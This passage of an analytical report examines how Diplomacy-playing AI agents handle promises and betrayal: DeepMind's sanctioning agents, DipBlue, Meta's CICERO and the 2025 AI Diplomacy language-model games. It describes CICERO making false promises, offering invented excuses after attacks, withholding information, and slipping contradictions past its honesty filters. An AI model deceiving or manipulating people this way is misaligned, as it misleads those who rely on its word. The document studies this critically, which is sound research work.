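The punishment is a commitment device because the designers set α before the game, and the agent can't lower it when punishing hurts its own position. The experiment also made the punishment easy to foresee, because all six of the Learned Deviator's opponents were certain to punish and the team tuned the Deviator against them over tens of thousands of games. The study doesn't test how many potential violators would hold back if they had to guess whether an unfamiliar opponent would punish them.

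The designers built the punishment in by hand, so the study provides very little evidence about agents that weren't built to punish. None of its agents learned to retaliate through training, and the analysis of incentives suggests that further training might remove the behavior. The main experiments also lack an agent that punishes only while it benefits from doing so, so we can't tell whether the fixed commitment deterred violators better than calculated retaliation would have.

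Formal contracts also make betrayal much easier to judge than it is between players who talk. A Sanctioning Agent never has to decide whether a vague assurance was a promise or whether a failed support was an accident, and violators cannot offer it excuses or apologies.

### DipBlue, an agent whose trust could recover

An older agent, DipBlue (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015), handled betrayal less rigidly. It exchanges simple formal messages proposing peace, alliances and particular orders. It keeps a trust ratio for every other player, which starts at 1. The ratio falls when a player attacks DipBlue or breaks an agreement, and rises when the player keeps an agreement or is close enough to attack but doesn't. The lower a player's ratio, the more value DipBlue places on attacking that player and the less likely it is to grant their requests. If the ratio falls far enough, DipBlue ends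 its peace with that player.

An attack by a trusted ally lowers trust more than the same attack by a known enemy. This resembles the finding that people punish disappointed expectations, although here the designers wrote it into the program. The same rule makes trust slow to return, because good behavior by a distrusted player also has a smaller effect. A former betrayer can still regain trust by behaving well, which is impossible with a Sanctioning Agent.

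Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games in each of nine scenarios. Against six copies of DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate, DipBlue finished in position 4.63 on average, where 1 is best. A version of DipBlue without negotiation or trust averaged 4.3. Since DumbBot can't negotiate, the main difference between the two versions was how DipBlue reacted to attacks. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that becoming more aggressive toward nearby attackers may have hurt it. With only 70 games each, a gap of a third of a place could also be luck.

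DipBlue did best when its partner was a version of itself that could negotiate but not detect betrayal, so DipBlue could betray it without consequences. Two full copies of DipBlue, which could detect each other's betrayals, did worse together than DipBlue did with that partner. Detection made betrayal less useful, but neither copy betrayed less as a result, because DipBlue could not learn from its games. Negotiating also did not make DipBlue a strong player overall. De Jonge and colleagues (2018) report that it did not bring a very large improvement over DumbBot.

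## How does CICERO decide whether to keep its word?

CICERO keeps a promise if the promised orders are still part of its plan when the turn ends. Unlike DeepMind's agents and DipBlue, it has no designer-written rule for responding to broken agreements.

The language model that writes CICERO's messages has 2.7 billion parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on nearly 13 million messages that people sent each other in about 40,000 games on webDiplomacy.

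### One turn, step by step

CICERO first predicts what every player will do, using the board, recent orders and its own conversations. A model that imitates human players makes the first guess, and the planning system then shifts it toward moves that would benefit the player making them. When predicting a player's moves, CICERO ignores its conversations with everyone else, because the victim of a planned attack would not know what CICERO had arranged with another player.

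CICERO then picks its own best orders. It also picks the plausible orders for England that would help CICERO most. These two sets of orders make up the intent. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent, filters remove the bad ones, and CICERO sends one of the rest. Here it asks whether England wants to stop fighting, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy.

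CICERO recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message. The paper shows how three possible replies from England would change it.

| England's reply | What CICERO expects | CICERO's new plan |
|---|---|---|
| It will leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | An 85% chance that England leaves | Pull the fleet back and start moving armies away from the coast |
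| France has fought it all game and can't be trusted | About a 90% chance that England attacks | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| It will leave the Channel if French units also leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Pull the fleet back but keep the armies on the coast |

When time runs out, CICERO submits the last plan it computed. In the second case, it offers peace and attacks Edinburgh in the same turn. England's distrust makes an English attack seem more likely, so CICERO attacks.

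### The planning rule

The planning algorithm, piKL, treats each turn as a game of its own. It assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Player *i* is assumed to maximize

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*ₖₗ(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, the probability it gives to each possible set of orders, and π₋ᵢ represents the other players' policies. The first term, *u*ᵢ, is the player's expected score. The anchor policy, τᵢ, contains the probabilities from the model that imitates people. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*ₖₗ, measures how far the player's policy departs from that anchor. It is zero if the two match and rises as the player favors orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets how heavily such departures count.

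If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders *a* a probability

πᵢ(*a*) ∝ τᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the expected score from those orders and the symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. An order is therefore likely if people often choose it or if it pays well. Each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

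Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has promised peace to a neighbor. After a conversation like theirs, people keep the peace 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Keeping faith has an expected score of 0.30 and attacking has 0.40, on a scale where a solo win is worth 1. With λ at 0.1, the calculation is:

- keeping faith: 0.9 × exp(0.30 / 0.1) ≈ 18.1
- attacking: 0.1 × exp(0.40 / 0.1) ≈ 5.5

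The chance of an attack is 5.5 / (18.1 + 5.5), or about 23%. A lower λ gives the extra score more influence.

| λ | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

CICERO has no direct measure of how closely a particular opponent follows human habits, so it considers six values of λ, normally ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. In this example, averaging over all six gives about a 69% chance of an attack.

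### How CICERO picks its own orders

These probabilities describe what CICERO expects of other players. It does not draw its own orders from them. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it submits the single set of orders with the highest value of

*u*ᵢ(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(*a*),

with λ at only 0.003. If CICERO were the player who had promised peace, its two options would come out as follows:

- keeping faith: 0.30 + 0.003 × log 0.9 ≈ 0.2997
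- attacking: 0.40 + 0.003 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.3931

CICERO would attack every time. The human tendency to keep promises would change its choice only if attacking gained less than 0.003 × log 9, about 0.007, or less than one percentage point of score. Even if people kept such promises 99 times out of 100, an attack would need to gain only about 0.014 for CICERO to choose it. The team chose a small λ here so that CICERO could depart from human habits when those habits led to poor moves.

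A promise affects CICERO's decision mainly by changing what the other player does. If England believes that France wants peace and moves its fleets away, France can safely send its own units elsewhere, which makes keeping the promise more valuable. But England's coast is then open, so attacking becomes more valuable too. CICERO compares the two options and chooses the more valuable one.

The conversation also affects which orders CICERO considers. There are too many possible sets of orders to evaluate, so it shortlists 35 for each player, favoring those with the highest probability under the imitation model. A betrayal that people almost never commit after a particular conversation might not make the list, and CICERO would then keep its word without having evaluated the betrayal.

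Talking changes CICERO's orders. The team compared the orders from its league games with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. In the actual games, CICERO gave or received about 2.6 supports a game for moves that the supported player actually made, compared with about 2.1 under the start-of-turn orders. The human players in those games averaged 3.5.

A larger λ would make CICERO follow human promise-keeping more closely, but it would also make CICERO easier to trick. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model changed its prediction to an 85% chance of Belgium. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treats the message as evidence of one, and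 an agent that relied on imitation alone could keep a promise it had never made.

### How a true message becomes a broken promise

CICERO bases each message on the orders it is planning at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to make CICERO as honest as possible and to help it coordinate with other players.

Human players often lie, so the team trained the language model to connect each message with the orders it implied, as estimated by a second model, rather than the orders its sender actually gave. They trained the second model on turns that seemed truthful, leaving out the 5% with the strongest signs of a lie. They measured those signs by estimating how likely someone was to complain on the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn".

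This method connects a message to the current plan, but the plan can change. Suppose CICERO is playing France and tells England that its fleet will return to the North Atlantic. Two minutes later, Germany offers to help France attack England. CICERO recomputes its plan, finds that the attack has a higher expected score, and submits it, breaking a promise that matched its plan when it sent the message.

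CICERO keeps no list of promises, and its planning rule has no separate penalty for breaking one. The earlier message can still affect the plan as described above, because it remains in the conversation that the imitation model uses. CICERO also has no step that makes it warn England. The model that decides whether to send another message uses the board and the past conversation, but not CICERO's current plan. A separate rule prompts CICERO to write to a player when its first plan of the turn involves cooperating with them, but there is no similar rule for a plan that has turned hostile.

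CICERO may have sent a few messages that were already out of date. To keep up with the league's five-minute turns, the team ran each conversation on a separate machine and used another to update the orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England, so that machine could finish a message based on a slightly old plan.

CICERO's promises about later turns are even less connected to what it will do. The planning system chooses intended orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the later ones. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* gives an example from the second turn of a game in which CICERO plays Austria. Italy is willing to attack Turkey but says it will need help in 1902. CICERO answers, "Of course, happy to do that!" It has not worked out whether helping in 1902 would be a good idea, and it will plan again from the new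 position when that year comes.

### What the filters hold back

An honest message about a planned attack would warn the victim. People rarely send such messages, so the language model's training data contains few examples of them. Two of CICERO's filters are especially important when it plans an attack.

One filter is meant to reject messages that contradict CICERO's plan. It estimates how likely the planned orders would seem with and without the message, and rejects the message if it makes them noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, experts had marked 20 as contradicting the plan. The filter rejected 13 of those 20 (65%), along with 24% of the other messages.

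The other filter looks for messages that would hurt CICERO's position. It takes eight candidate messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates CICERO's score if it then carried out its plan. If the estimates differ enough, which the team expected to happen about 15% of the time, the filter removes the worst three and CICERO chooses at random from the rest.

Suppose France plans to seize Belgium from England. The filters would tend to treat three possible messages as follows.

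| Message to England | Probable result |
|---|---|
| France is about to attack Belgium | The value filter rejects it, because England would defend |
| France will support the English army in Belgium | The contradiction filter rejects it, because it makes the planned attack seem less likely |
| France wonders what England thinks of Russia | Both filters accept it |

England will therefore probably hear about something other than Belgium. Noam Brown, one of the CICERO researchers, told the press that the team filtered out the most extreme deception but that CICERO would sometimes "strategically leave out information" (Pradeep, 2022, *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*).

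A false reassurance to England could leave it unprepared and raise CICERO's expected score, so only the contradiction filter is likely to block the message. That filter missed 7 of the 20 contradictions in the test. Bakhtin and colleagues call CICERO's dialogue "largely honest", but critics dispute that description.

### Where could CICERO hold a grudge?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and does not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. CICERO has no equivalent of the Sanctioning Agent's formula or DipBlue's trust ratios.

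The value model estimates future scores from the current and previous positions, recent orders and a few facts such as the year, but not from messages. If CICERO attacks England, the estimate for a given resulting position is the same whether CICERO had promised peace or declared war. A broken promise to CICERO therefore can't raise the model's estimate for revenge. The model also can't account for England being angrier about an attack that broke a promise, although Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do punish broken promises more.

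The value model may still account for retaliation against the attack itself. The team trained it on games in which copies of the agent played one another while staying close to human habits. If people tend to strike back when attacked, those games should include some retaliation, and the model could learn that attacking tends to hurt the attacker later. It could also learn that this harm shrinks near the end of a game, since the year is one of its inputs. Either lesson would help CICERO predict the effects of retaliation without giving it a desire to retaliate.

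Past hostility can also change CICERO's predictions. If England attacked last turn or sent hostile messages, the imitation model may predict an attack, and CICERO may guard its border or attack first. This could look like a grudge to England, but CICERO would become less hostile once it predicted that England would be peaceful and it had nothing to gain by fighting.

CICERO also has a limited memory of betrayals. The imitation model accepts at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which must cover the board, the orders and the conversations. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so the messages surrounding an early betrayal have probably dropped out of the model's input by the final years.

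If CICERO holds a grudge, it most plausibly comes from the human play that CICERO imitates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people in a certain position attack their betrayer 60% of the time and make a more profitable move elsewhere 10% of the time. CICERO's rule for choosing its own orders would then favor revenge over the other move only if revenge lowered its expected score by less than 0.003 × log 6, or about half a percentage point. A Sanctioning Agent has no such fixed limit, since it will give up more when it can hurt the violator more.

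Even this weak preference can lead CICERO to take revenge when doing so doesn't lower its expected score. In December 2022, CICERO's researchers answered questions from the public through the account MetaAI_Official. One reply, signed "NB" (presumably Noam Brown), said that CICERO always tries to maximize its own score, but that when all its options are equally good, for example because it is certain to lose, it plays in a human-like way, which may include retaliating against its attackers. This matches the formula, in which the human-likelihood term decides when every option has the same expected score. Such an attack would be revenge copied from people, and it would do little to show emotional commitment because CICERO gives up nothing to carry it out.

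CICERO can also sound remorseful. The news site Vice reported Meta's claim, made in a video, that CICERO apologizes for its more aggressive moves and explains its tactical reasons, and that this helps it work with former enemies. The language model could have learned to apologize from the human games. CICERO's intents contain only moves, so an apology does not represent a separate decision to make amends. An apology can still affect the game by changing how the recipient acts or how CICERO expects the recipient to act.

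Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, said that many human players will "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". Pradeep attributes the remark to a blog post. Meta AI's written announcement, *CICERO* (2022), credits Goff as a contributor but does not include the remark. Goff was an author of the scientific paper, to which he contributed Diplomacy expertise and helped label data, so he knew CICERO's play well but was not an independent judge. The paper does not measure how often CICERO retaliated.

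CICERO's design mostly supports Goff's claim that it never takes revenge. It would rarely give up more than a small part of its expected score to do so, but "never" is too strong if it retaliates in lost positions, as his own team wrote in a reply that it may. Goff also said that CICERO doesn't soften its approach, as human players often do. The same small λ explains both observations, because it means CICERO gives up very little expected score either to punish an enemy or to spare an ally.

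## Did CICERO betray its allies?

CICERO played its 40 league games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, and sent 5,277 messages to the 82 people it played against. Its average score was more than double theirs. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants within the league. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game message suggesting that anyone had recognized it as a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat afterward.

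### What Meta claimed

The Meta team wrote that it had controlled CICERO's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, who co-wrote the paper, went further in a social media post, writing that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", though he added that it sometimes changes its mind.

The team gave a fuller version that December, when it took questions from the public as MetaAI_Official. Someone signing as "AM", presumably Alexander Miller, wrote that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its plan, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff agreed, saying that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, because the team could see that it meant each message when it sent it.

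These claims are about what CICERO planned when it wrote a message, so they can be true even if it later broke a promise. The word "largely" also allows for exceptions, and the team acknowledges in its paper that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

### Four accusations

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of CICERO's games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people. By their standards, a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and later carries it out.

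Their main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. Park and O'Gara (2023) give the messages in order in a summary also titled *AI Deception*. The last column of the table below adds the plan CICERO would have needed to have for each of its messages to be honest.

| Step | Message | Plan that would make it honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CICERO proposes to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England holds | An attack on England |
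| 2 | Germany agrees to invade | |
| 3 | CICERO offers England an alliance and promises to "support the North Sea" | French support for England |
| 4 | England accepts | |
| 5 | CICERO tells Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him" | A German attack, with no French support for England |

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this sequence, because CICERO offered England the alliance only after planning the attack with Germany. Their point is strong but doesn't quite rule out a change of mind. CICERO recomputed its orders after every message, so within one five-minute turn it could have planned to attack England, then to support England, then to attack again. Each message would then have been true when CICERO sent it. But this would take two reversals in quick succession, and nothing in the messages suggests that it happened.

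It seems more likely that CICERO's checks failed to catch the problem with the promise to England. The intent behind that promise would have covered only French and English orders, leaving out the German attack. The filter for contradictions would have compared the promise only with France's orders and England's expected orders, not with anything CICERO had arranged with Germany.

That filter also missed 7 of the 20 contradictory messages in Meta's own test. If the test messages resembled those in the league, about 0.9% of the messages that passed the filter contradicted CICERO's plan, or nearly 50 of the 5,277 it sent. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only seven messages and ignores the other filters. Many of the contradictions were probably harmless slips.

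If the filter did fail here, the promise was false when CICERO made it, as Park and colleagues say. Their word "premeditated" is harder to defend. It implies that CICERO offered the alliance in order to leave England exposed, but CICERO planned moves and then wrote messages to fit them, so it had no step at which it could plan that deception. The filter that compares messages by their strategic value may have favored a more reassuring message, but that would not amount to designing a fake alliance in advance.

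The message in step 5 looks the most damning, but it doesn't show that CICERO planned to mislead England. The language model that wrote it could read CICERO's conversations with all six other players, so it could have learned from them what England believed. Even so, CICERO never corrected England and used England's mistake to encourage Germany.

A record of the orders CICERO was planning when it sent each message would settle the question. Goff described watching CICERO "under the hood", so the team evidently had this information, but Park and colleagues worked from the transcripts.

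The second accusation comes from the same game. CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both would keep their units out of, and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England. In this case the promise came first, and there is no evidence that CICERO was already planning an attack when it made the promise. Park and colleagues class the episode as a betrayal but don't call it premeditated. Meta's explanation that the plan changed fits this episode well.

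But the promise was weak from the start, because a demilitarized zone is useful only if it lasts several turns, and CICERO planned its orders one turn at a time. It may also have offered such zones partly because it was imitating examples. The Meta team's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how the team improved CICERO's first message in each game by showing the language model sample messages that experts had written. In one of the two published samples, Austria offers Germany a demilitarized zone in Tyrolia and Bohemia.

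In another game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. Russia asked why, and said that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO answered that it had thought Russia "would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me". CICERO's planning could easily produce a betrayal for this reason, since keeping the peace looks worse once it predicts that an ally will attack. But the answer is poor evidence that this happened, because Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents gave CICERO limited control over the explanations it offered for its actions. The language model may have written what a human playing Austria would say.

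The last accusation concerns a plain falsehood. CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of plan can't explain this statement, which was false when CICERO wrote it. The falsehood broke no agreement, so it is weak evidence of how CICERO treated its allies, but it does show that the honesty controls were narrow. They connected messages to planned moves, and on other subjects CICERO wrote the kind of thing people write.

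In *Byte-size lies*, Cell Press' news release for the survey's publication in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, Park said that AI deception generally arises because a strategy based on deception turned out to work best. This explanation doesn't fit CICERO very well. The games it played against itself contained no messages, so a false promise could never have earned it a reward. It learned to write by imitating people, some of whom were lying.

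Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions. In a statement to the news agency AFP, which SpaceDaily carried, it called CICERO "purely a research project" trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. This addresses the worry that a deceptive system might reach the public, but Meta did not say whether Lewis's claim was wrong.

### How far can selected transcripts go?

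Park and colleagues write that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies". The same group's article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, says that it "regularly betrayed other players". Their examples can't show that the betrayal was systematic or regular. They describe four episodes in detail and say they found numerous others, but don't count them. Two of the four come from the same game, which CICERO won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

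One clear case would refute the claim that CICERO never intentionally backstabs, and the North Sea exchange is probably such a case, unless "intentionally" requires a plan to deceive. But a few cases can't show that CICERO wasn't largely honest, because that depends on thousands of messages that nobody has quoted. To estimate a rate of betrayal, someone would have to count the promises CICERO made and broke, and do the same for the people it played, who might have betrayed their allies more often.

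The published games may also be an unusual sample. Meta told the players about CICERO only after the study, then asked for consent to publish their interactions with it. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess, since a player CICERO had betrayed might refuse out of annoyance or agree in order to expose it.

### A count of broken commitments

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues counted betrayals in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. The team recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them beforehand that they would face a machine. Games typically lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each.

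Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they were planning. They marked every message they sent as the truth, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as the truth or a lie. CICERO couldn't mark its own lies, so the researchers also needed a measure that would work for both CICERO and humans. They trained a program to translate English messages into structured statements about moves, then compared those statements with the sender's final orders. In an example from USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Germany promises to support an English invasion of Sweden, and the researchers check whether it does. If Germany didn't give that support, the program recorded a broken commitment, even if Germany had meant the promise and changed its mind later.

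| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to another CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than CICERO, but the difference is less clear than the table suggests. When the team checked a sample of messages, only about half of those the program had flagged were broken commitments, and the program had missed 29% of the real ones.

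The rates are also per message, and CICERO sent far more messages than people did. Per game, each copy of CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments, nearly the same as the 1.4 or so that each person broke. Many messages promise nothing, so the rates don't mean that CICERO kept more than 99% of its promises. DeepMind's figures for the Learned Deviator, however, do give the share of contracts it kept.

The program can also miss a broken promise if the promise was vague. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with CICERO's Turkey and then deceived it, but the program found no broken commitment because the agreement didn't name a move. The program might well have caught the promise to support the North Sea, but it could easily have missed CICERO attacking an ally it had promised only friendship.

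People marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, and caught only five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other.

Human players also lied more to CICERO than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, about 5% of the total, and 45 of their messages to other people, about 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues say players did this "believing that Cicero does not hold grudges". The commitment theory predicts that people will take advantage of an opponent known not to retaliate. But people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine, and CICERO was usually the more dangerous rival.

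CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been only as good as the human players. CICERO's advantage was greatest as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and the human players with 1.0. The two were almost level as Italy.

To test whether talking helped CICERO succeed, the team ran 180 games among copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three could use ordinary dialogue, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. Messages about moves worked best, but were worth only 0.2 centers more than random messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers.

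CICERO was also less persuasive than people. The team counted a success when a player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. People adopted 10.9% of CICERO's suggestions and 21.1% of those from other people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through strategy rather than communication. Their evidence is good for games among copies of CICERO but weaker for games with people, because they did not test a silent CICERO against human players, who may respond to promises in ways that copies don't. If their conclusion is right, CICERO's promises brought it little, honest or not, and its gains from betraying allies came mostly from the attacks themselves.

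### Silence before an attack

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, says in *AI Finds A Way* that CICERO generally didn't lie about what it was doing, and that there was "a good strategic reason" for this. Each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later, so lies work only if used sparingly.

When CICERO had decided to attack an ally or do something else the ally would dislike, it stopped writing to them. According to Zijlstra, it generated candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter for strategic value rejected all of them. It also sometimes failed to reply when an ally turned down its plan and suggested one that suited CICERO less.

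If CICERO was still working with that player, it would often open the next turn by apologizing, saying that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that CICERO picked this up from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. He reports that the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. Partners often accepted that it had made an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, which left CICERO much better off.

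The excuse was presumably false in most cases, because CICERO recomputed its plan whenever a message arrived. Zijlstra's account is therefore hard to reconcile with Goff's statement that CICERO lied only by accident. Nobody designed the excuse, but it was a recurring falsehood that helped CICERO keep allies it had just let down. The honesty controls didn't prevent it, because they covered CICERO's planned moves and not the reasons it gave for earlier ones.

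Going silent is more honest than making a false promise, but it protects an ally only if the ally takes it as a warning. Each negotiation lasts only five minutes, so a quiet partner might just be busy writing to somebody else.

Zijlstra is describing games he watched as a member of the team, and he doesn't say how often any of this happened. CICERO also couldn't work out his reason for lying sparingly, because it never estimated how a lie would affect an ally's trust in later turns.

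### Did its loyalty hold when it was costly?

None of these accounts includes a case in which CICERO gave up a clear gain to stay loyal to an ally. It isn't clear that anyone has looked for one, and such a case would be easy to miss because an ally who is never attacked has no reason to complain. Researchers could check CICERO's calculations for turns when attacking an ally had the higher expected score but CICERO didn't attack.

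The league's rules made some betrayals very tempting. If no one had won by the end of 1908, the game ended and the players shared the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each held. Suppose that before the last turn France has 10 centers, England 8, Germany and Turkey 6 each, and Italy 4. France's share is 100 / 252, or 39.7%. If France takes one center from its ally England, its share rises to 121 / 258, or 46.9%.

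France would gain about 7 percentage points. In the earlier example, where CICERO chose its own orders, the human habit of keeping promises was worth less than one point. By that measure, even an attack with a 10% chance of success would be worth trying if failure lost nothing. England would also have no later turn to respond. In earlier years CICERO had more reason to hold back, because its value model could predict that an attacked neighbor would fight.

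The transcripts are consistent with this. CICERO as Austria kept its agreement with Russia until, by its own explanation, it expected Russia to attack. CICERO as France dropped its agreement with England when it saw a chance to attack alongside Germany. Neither transcript shows how much CICERO expected to gain by breaking its agreement, so we can't tell from them how large a gain it would have turned down to keep one.

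CICERO had something like a commitment to honesty in its messages. Its designers decided in advance that its messages should match its current plan, and accepted that it might lose points when a lie would have served it better. They put no comparable restriction on its moves. An ally could therefore put some trust in what CICERO said it was about to do, but had little reason to expect CICERO to remain an ally once an attack looked better.

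## How did the 2025 language-model games work, and what happened in them?

CICERO had a planning system to choose its moves and a language model to write its messages. In AI Diplomacy, each country has a single general-purpose language model that does both jobs, and no part of the software calculates whether an attack would benefit the country.

Alex Duffy built the contest with the developer Tyler Marques and other collaborators, and Every launched it on June 5, 2025. They wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word when competing. In each negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Every published the code and streamed the games on Twitch. Duffy (2025) reports in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that 50,000 people watched live.

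### One turn in the harness

A language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next unless the software around it (the harness) includes it again, so the harness largely determines what each player knows. Duffy's team first gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze, and the models gave random orders that often broke the rules. Sam Paech, one of the collaborators, asked whether a person could play from that information. A person obviously couldn't, so the team rewrote the board as plain text.

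Duffy and colleagues describe a later version in their paper, first released in August 2025. It has three main steps each turn.

| Step | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The board, past orders, recent messages, and its own goals, ratings and diary | Messages to one player or to all |
| Summary | The board, the round's messages, a condensed diary, and its goals and ratings | Agreements, intentions, new ratings and new goals |
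| Orders | The board, its legal orders, past orders, and its goals, ratings and recent diary entries | Its reasoning, then an order for each unit |

For each unit, the board text lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers that the player doesn't own. For an Italian army in Venice, for instance, it shows that Austria holds neighboring Trieste. The published examples list these centers the same way whoever owns them, so even if Austria is Italy's ally, the text given to Italy's model still lists Trieste every turn as the closest center it could take.

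All seven models write their messages at the same time, so none can answer a message until the next round of negotiation. The paper's own tests allowed three rounds per turn. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or writes something the software can't read, the software tries again. If that fails too, the software sends no message or orders the unit to hold. A technical fault can therefore cause a model to go silent or fail to make a move it promised.

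### What carries over from a betrayal

Suppose that in Spring 1903 France promises England to stay out of the English Channel, then sends a fleet there. In the Fall, England's model receives a list of past orders that includes the French move but not the promise. If the model wrote in its summary that France would stay out of the Channel, it can infer that France broke its word. If it wrote only that relations with France were good, it has no record that France had promised not to make the move.

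The summary prompt warns the model about this. It states that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, and must pass on the important points to its "future self". (The published template for later prompts does have a space for the current round's messages, so the model may see more than the warning suggests.)

Over a long game, a model loses detail from its early notes, because the order prompt includes only recent diary entries and the summary step uses a condensed diary. By 1915, England's model might have no record of what France did in 1903 except the label "Enemy". The harness includes the current ratings in each new prompt, so a model whose prompt rates France as an enemy has some reason to treat France as one and then give it the same rating again. This could produce a grudge that nobody intended and that the model could no longer explain. But a model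 that never wrote down a betrayal may cooperate with the betrayer again, which would look like forgiveness.

Duffy and colleagues' Critical State Analysis could distinguish these cases. It replays a single turn between 30 and 120 times with one thing changed. Researchers could change only France's label, from "Enemy" to "Neutral", and see whether England still attacked. The team used the tool to compare prompts and methods of persuasion, but does not report this test.

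The team tried leaving past orders out of the order prompt because models seemed to be copying their earlier moves. This made the orders of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, more accurate. With the shortened prompt, a model's only record of past attacks when it writes its orders is its own notes and ratings.

The timing of the ratings favors the betrayer. As Duffy and colleagues explain, the harness collects ratings after each negotiation round, so a player who attacks in the Spring can send the victim an excuse before the victim next rates the attacker.

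Models usually rated one another as neutral at the start, and their ratings moved toward the extremes as the game went on. As a model gained centers, it rated the others much lower, while their ratings of it stayed more neutral. An "enemy" rating may just identify the next target rather than show growing resentment, because a player with 14 centers has to take four more from the surviving players to win. Claude Opus 4 was the one exception to the pattern.

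Two players often rated their relationship differently. GPT-4o rated the other player lower than that player rated it in more than 40% of its relationships, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated the other player higher in about 40% of its own. A model that mistakes a merely friendly neighbor for an ally is probably more likely to leave a border unguarded.

### Instructions that could produce a betrayal

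The system prompt sets out each model's role and gives it the goal of "world domination" through 18 supply centers. It includes the advice "Expand aggressively" and discourages passive hold moves. The order prompt repeats the target of 18 and adds, "Nothing else will do."

A model could betray an ally just by following these instructions, since the nearest center left to take may belong to that ally. Requiring 18 centers also makes a draw worthless, which removes one reason to stay allied. To a lesser extent, the advice against holding conflicts with promises to stay put, which are common in Diplomacy. If England has told France that its army in Belgium won't move, a model that avoids holds must give that army another order, and two of the provinces it could move to, Picardy and Burgundy, are French.

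The summary prompt tells the model to list the moves it has agreed to and to state "whether you intend to fulfil them". A model that had never thought of breaking its word now has to consider doing so every turn, as if it were an ordinary choice. The wording may also suggest that the designers expect some agreements to fail. The prompt could instead remind a model of a promise it would otherwise have forgotten, and the paper reports no test of which effect is stronger. The model answers after it has sent its messages, so even a plain "no" doesn't prove that it was lying when it made the promise.

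The models probably broke some promises unintentionally. The order prompt lists the supports a model can give to its own units, but the model has to work out which of another player's units it could support, so helping an ally takes more map-reading than helping itself. The models were not good at this, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders in the benchmark games.

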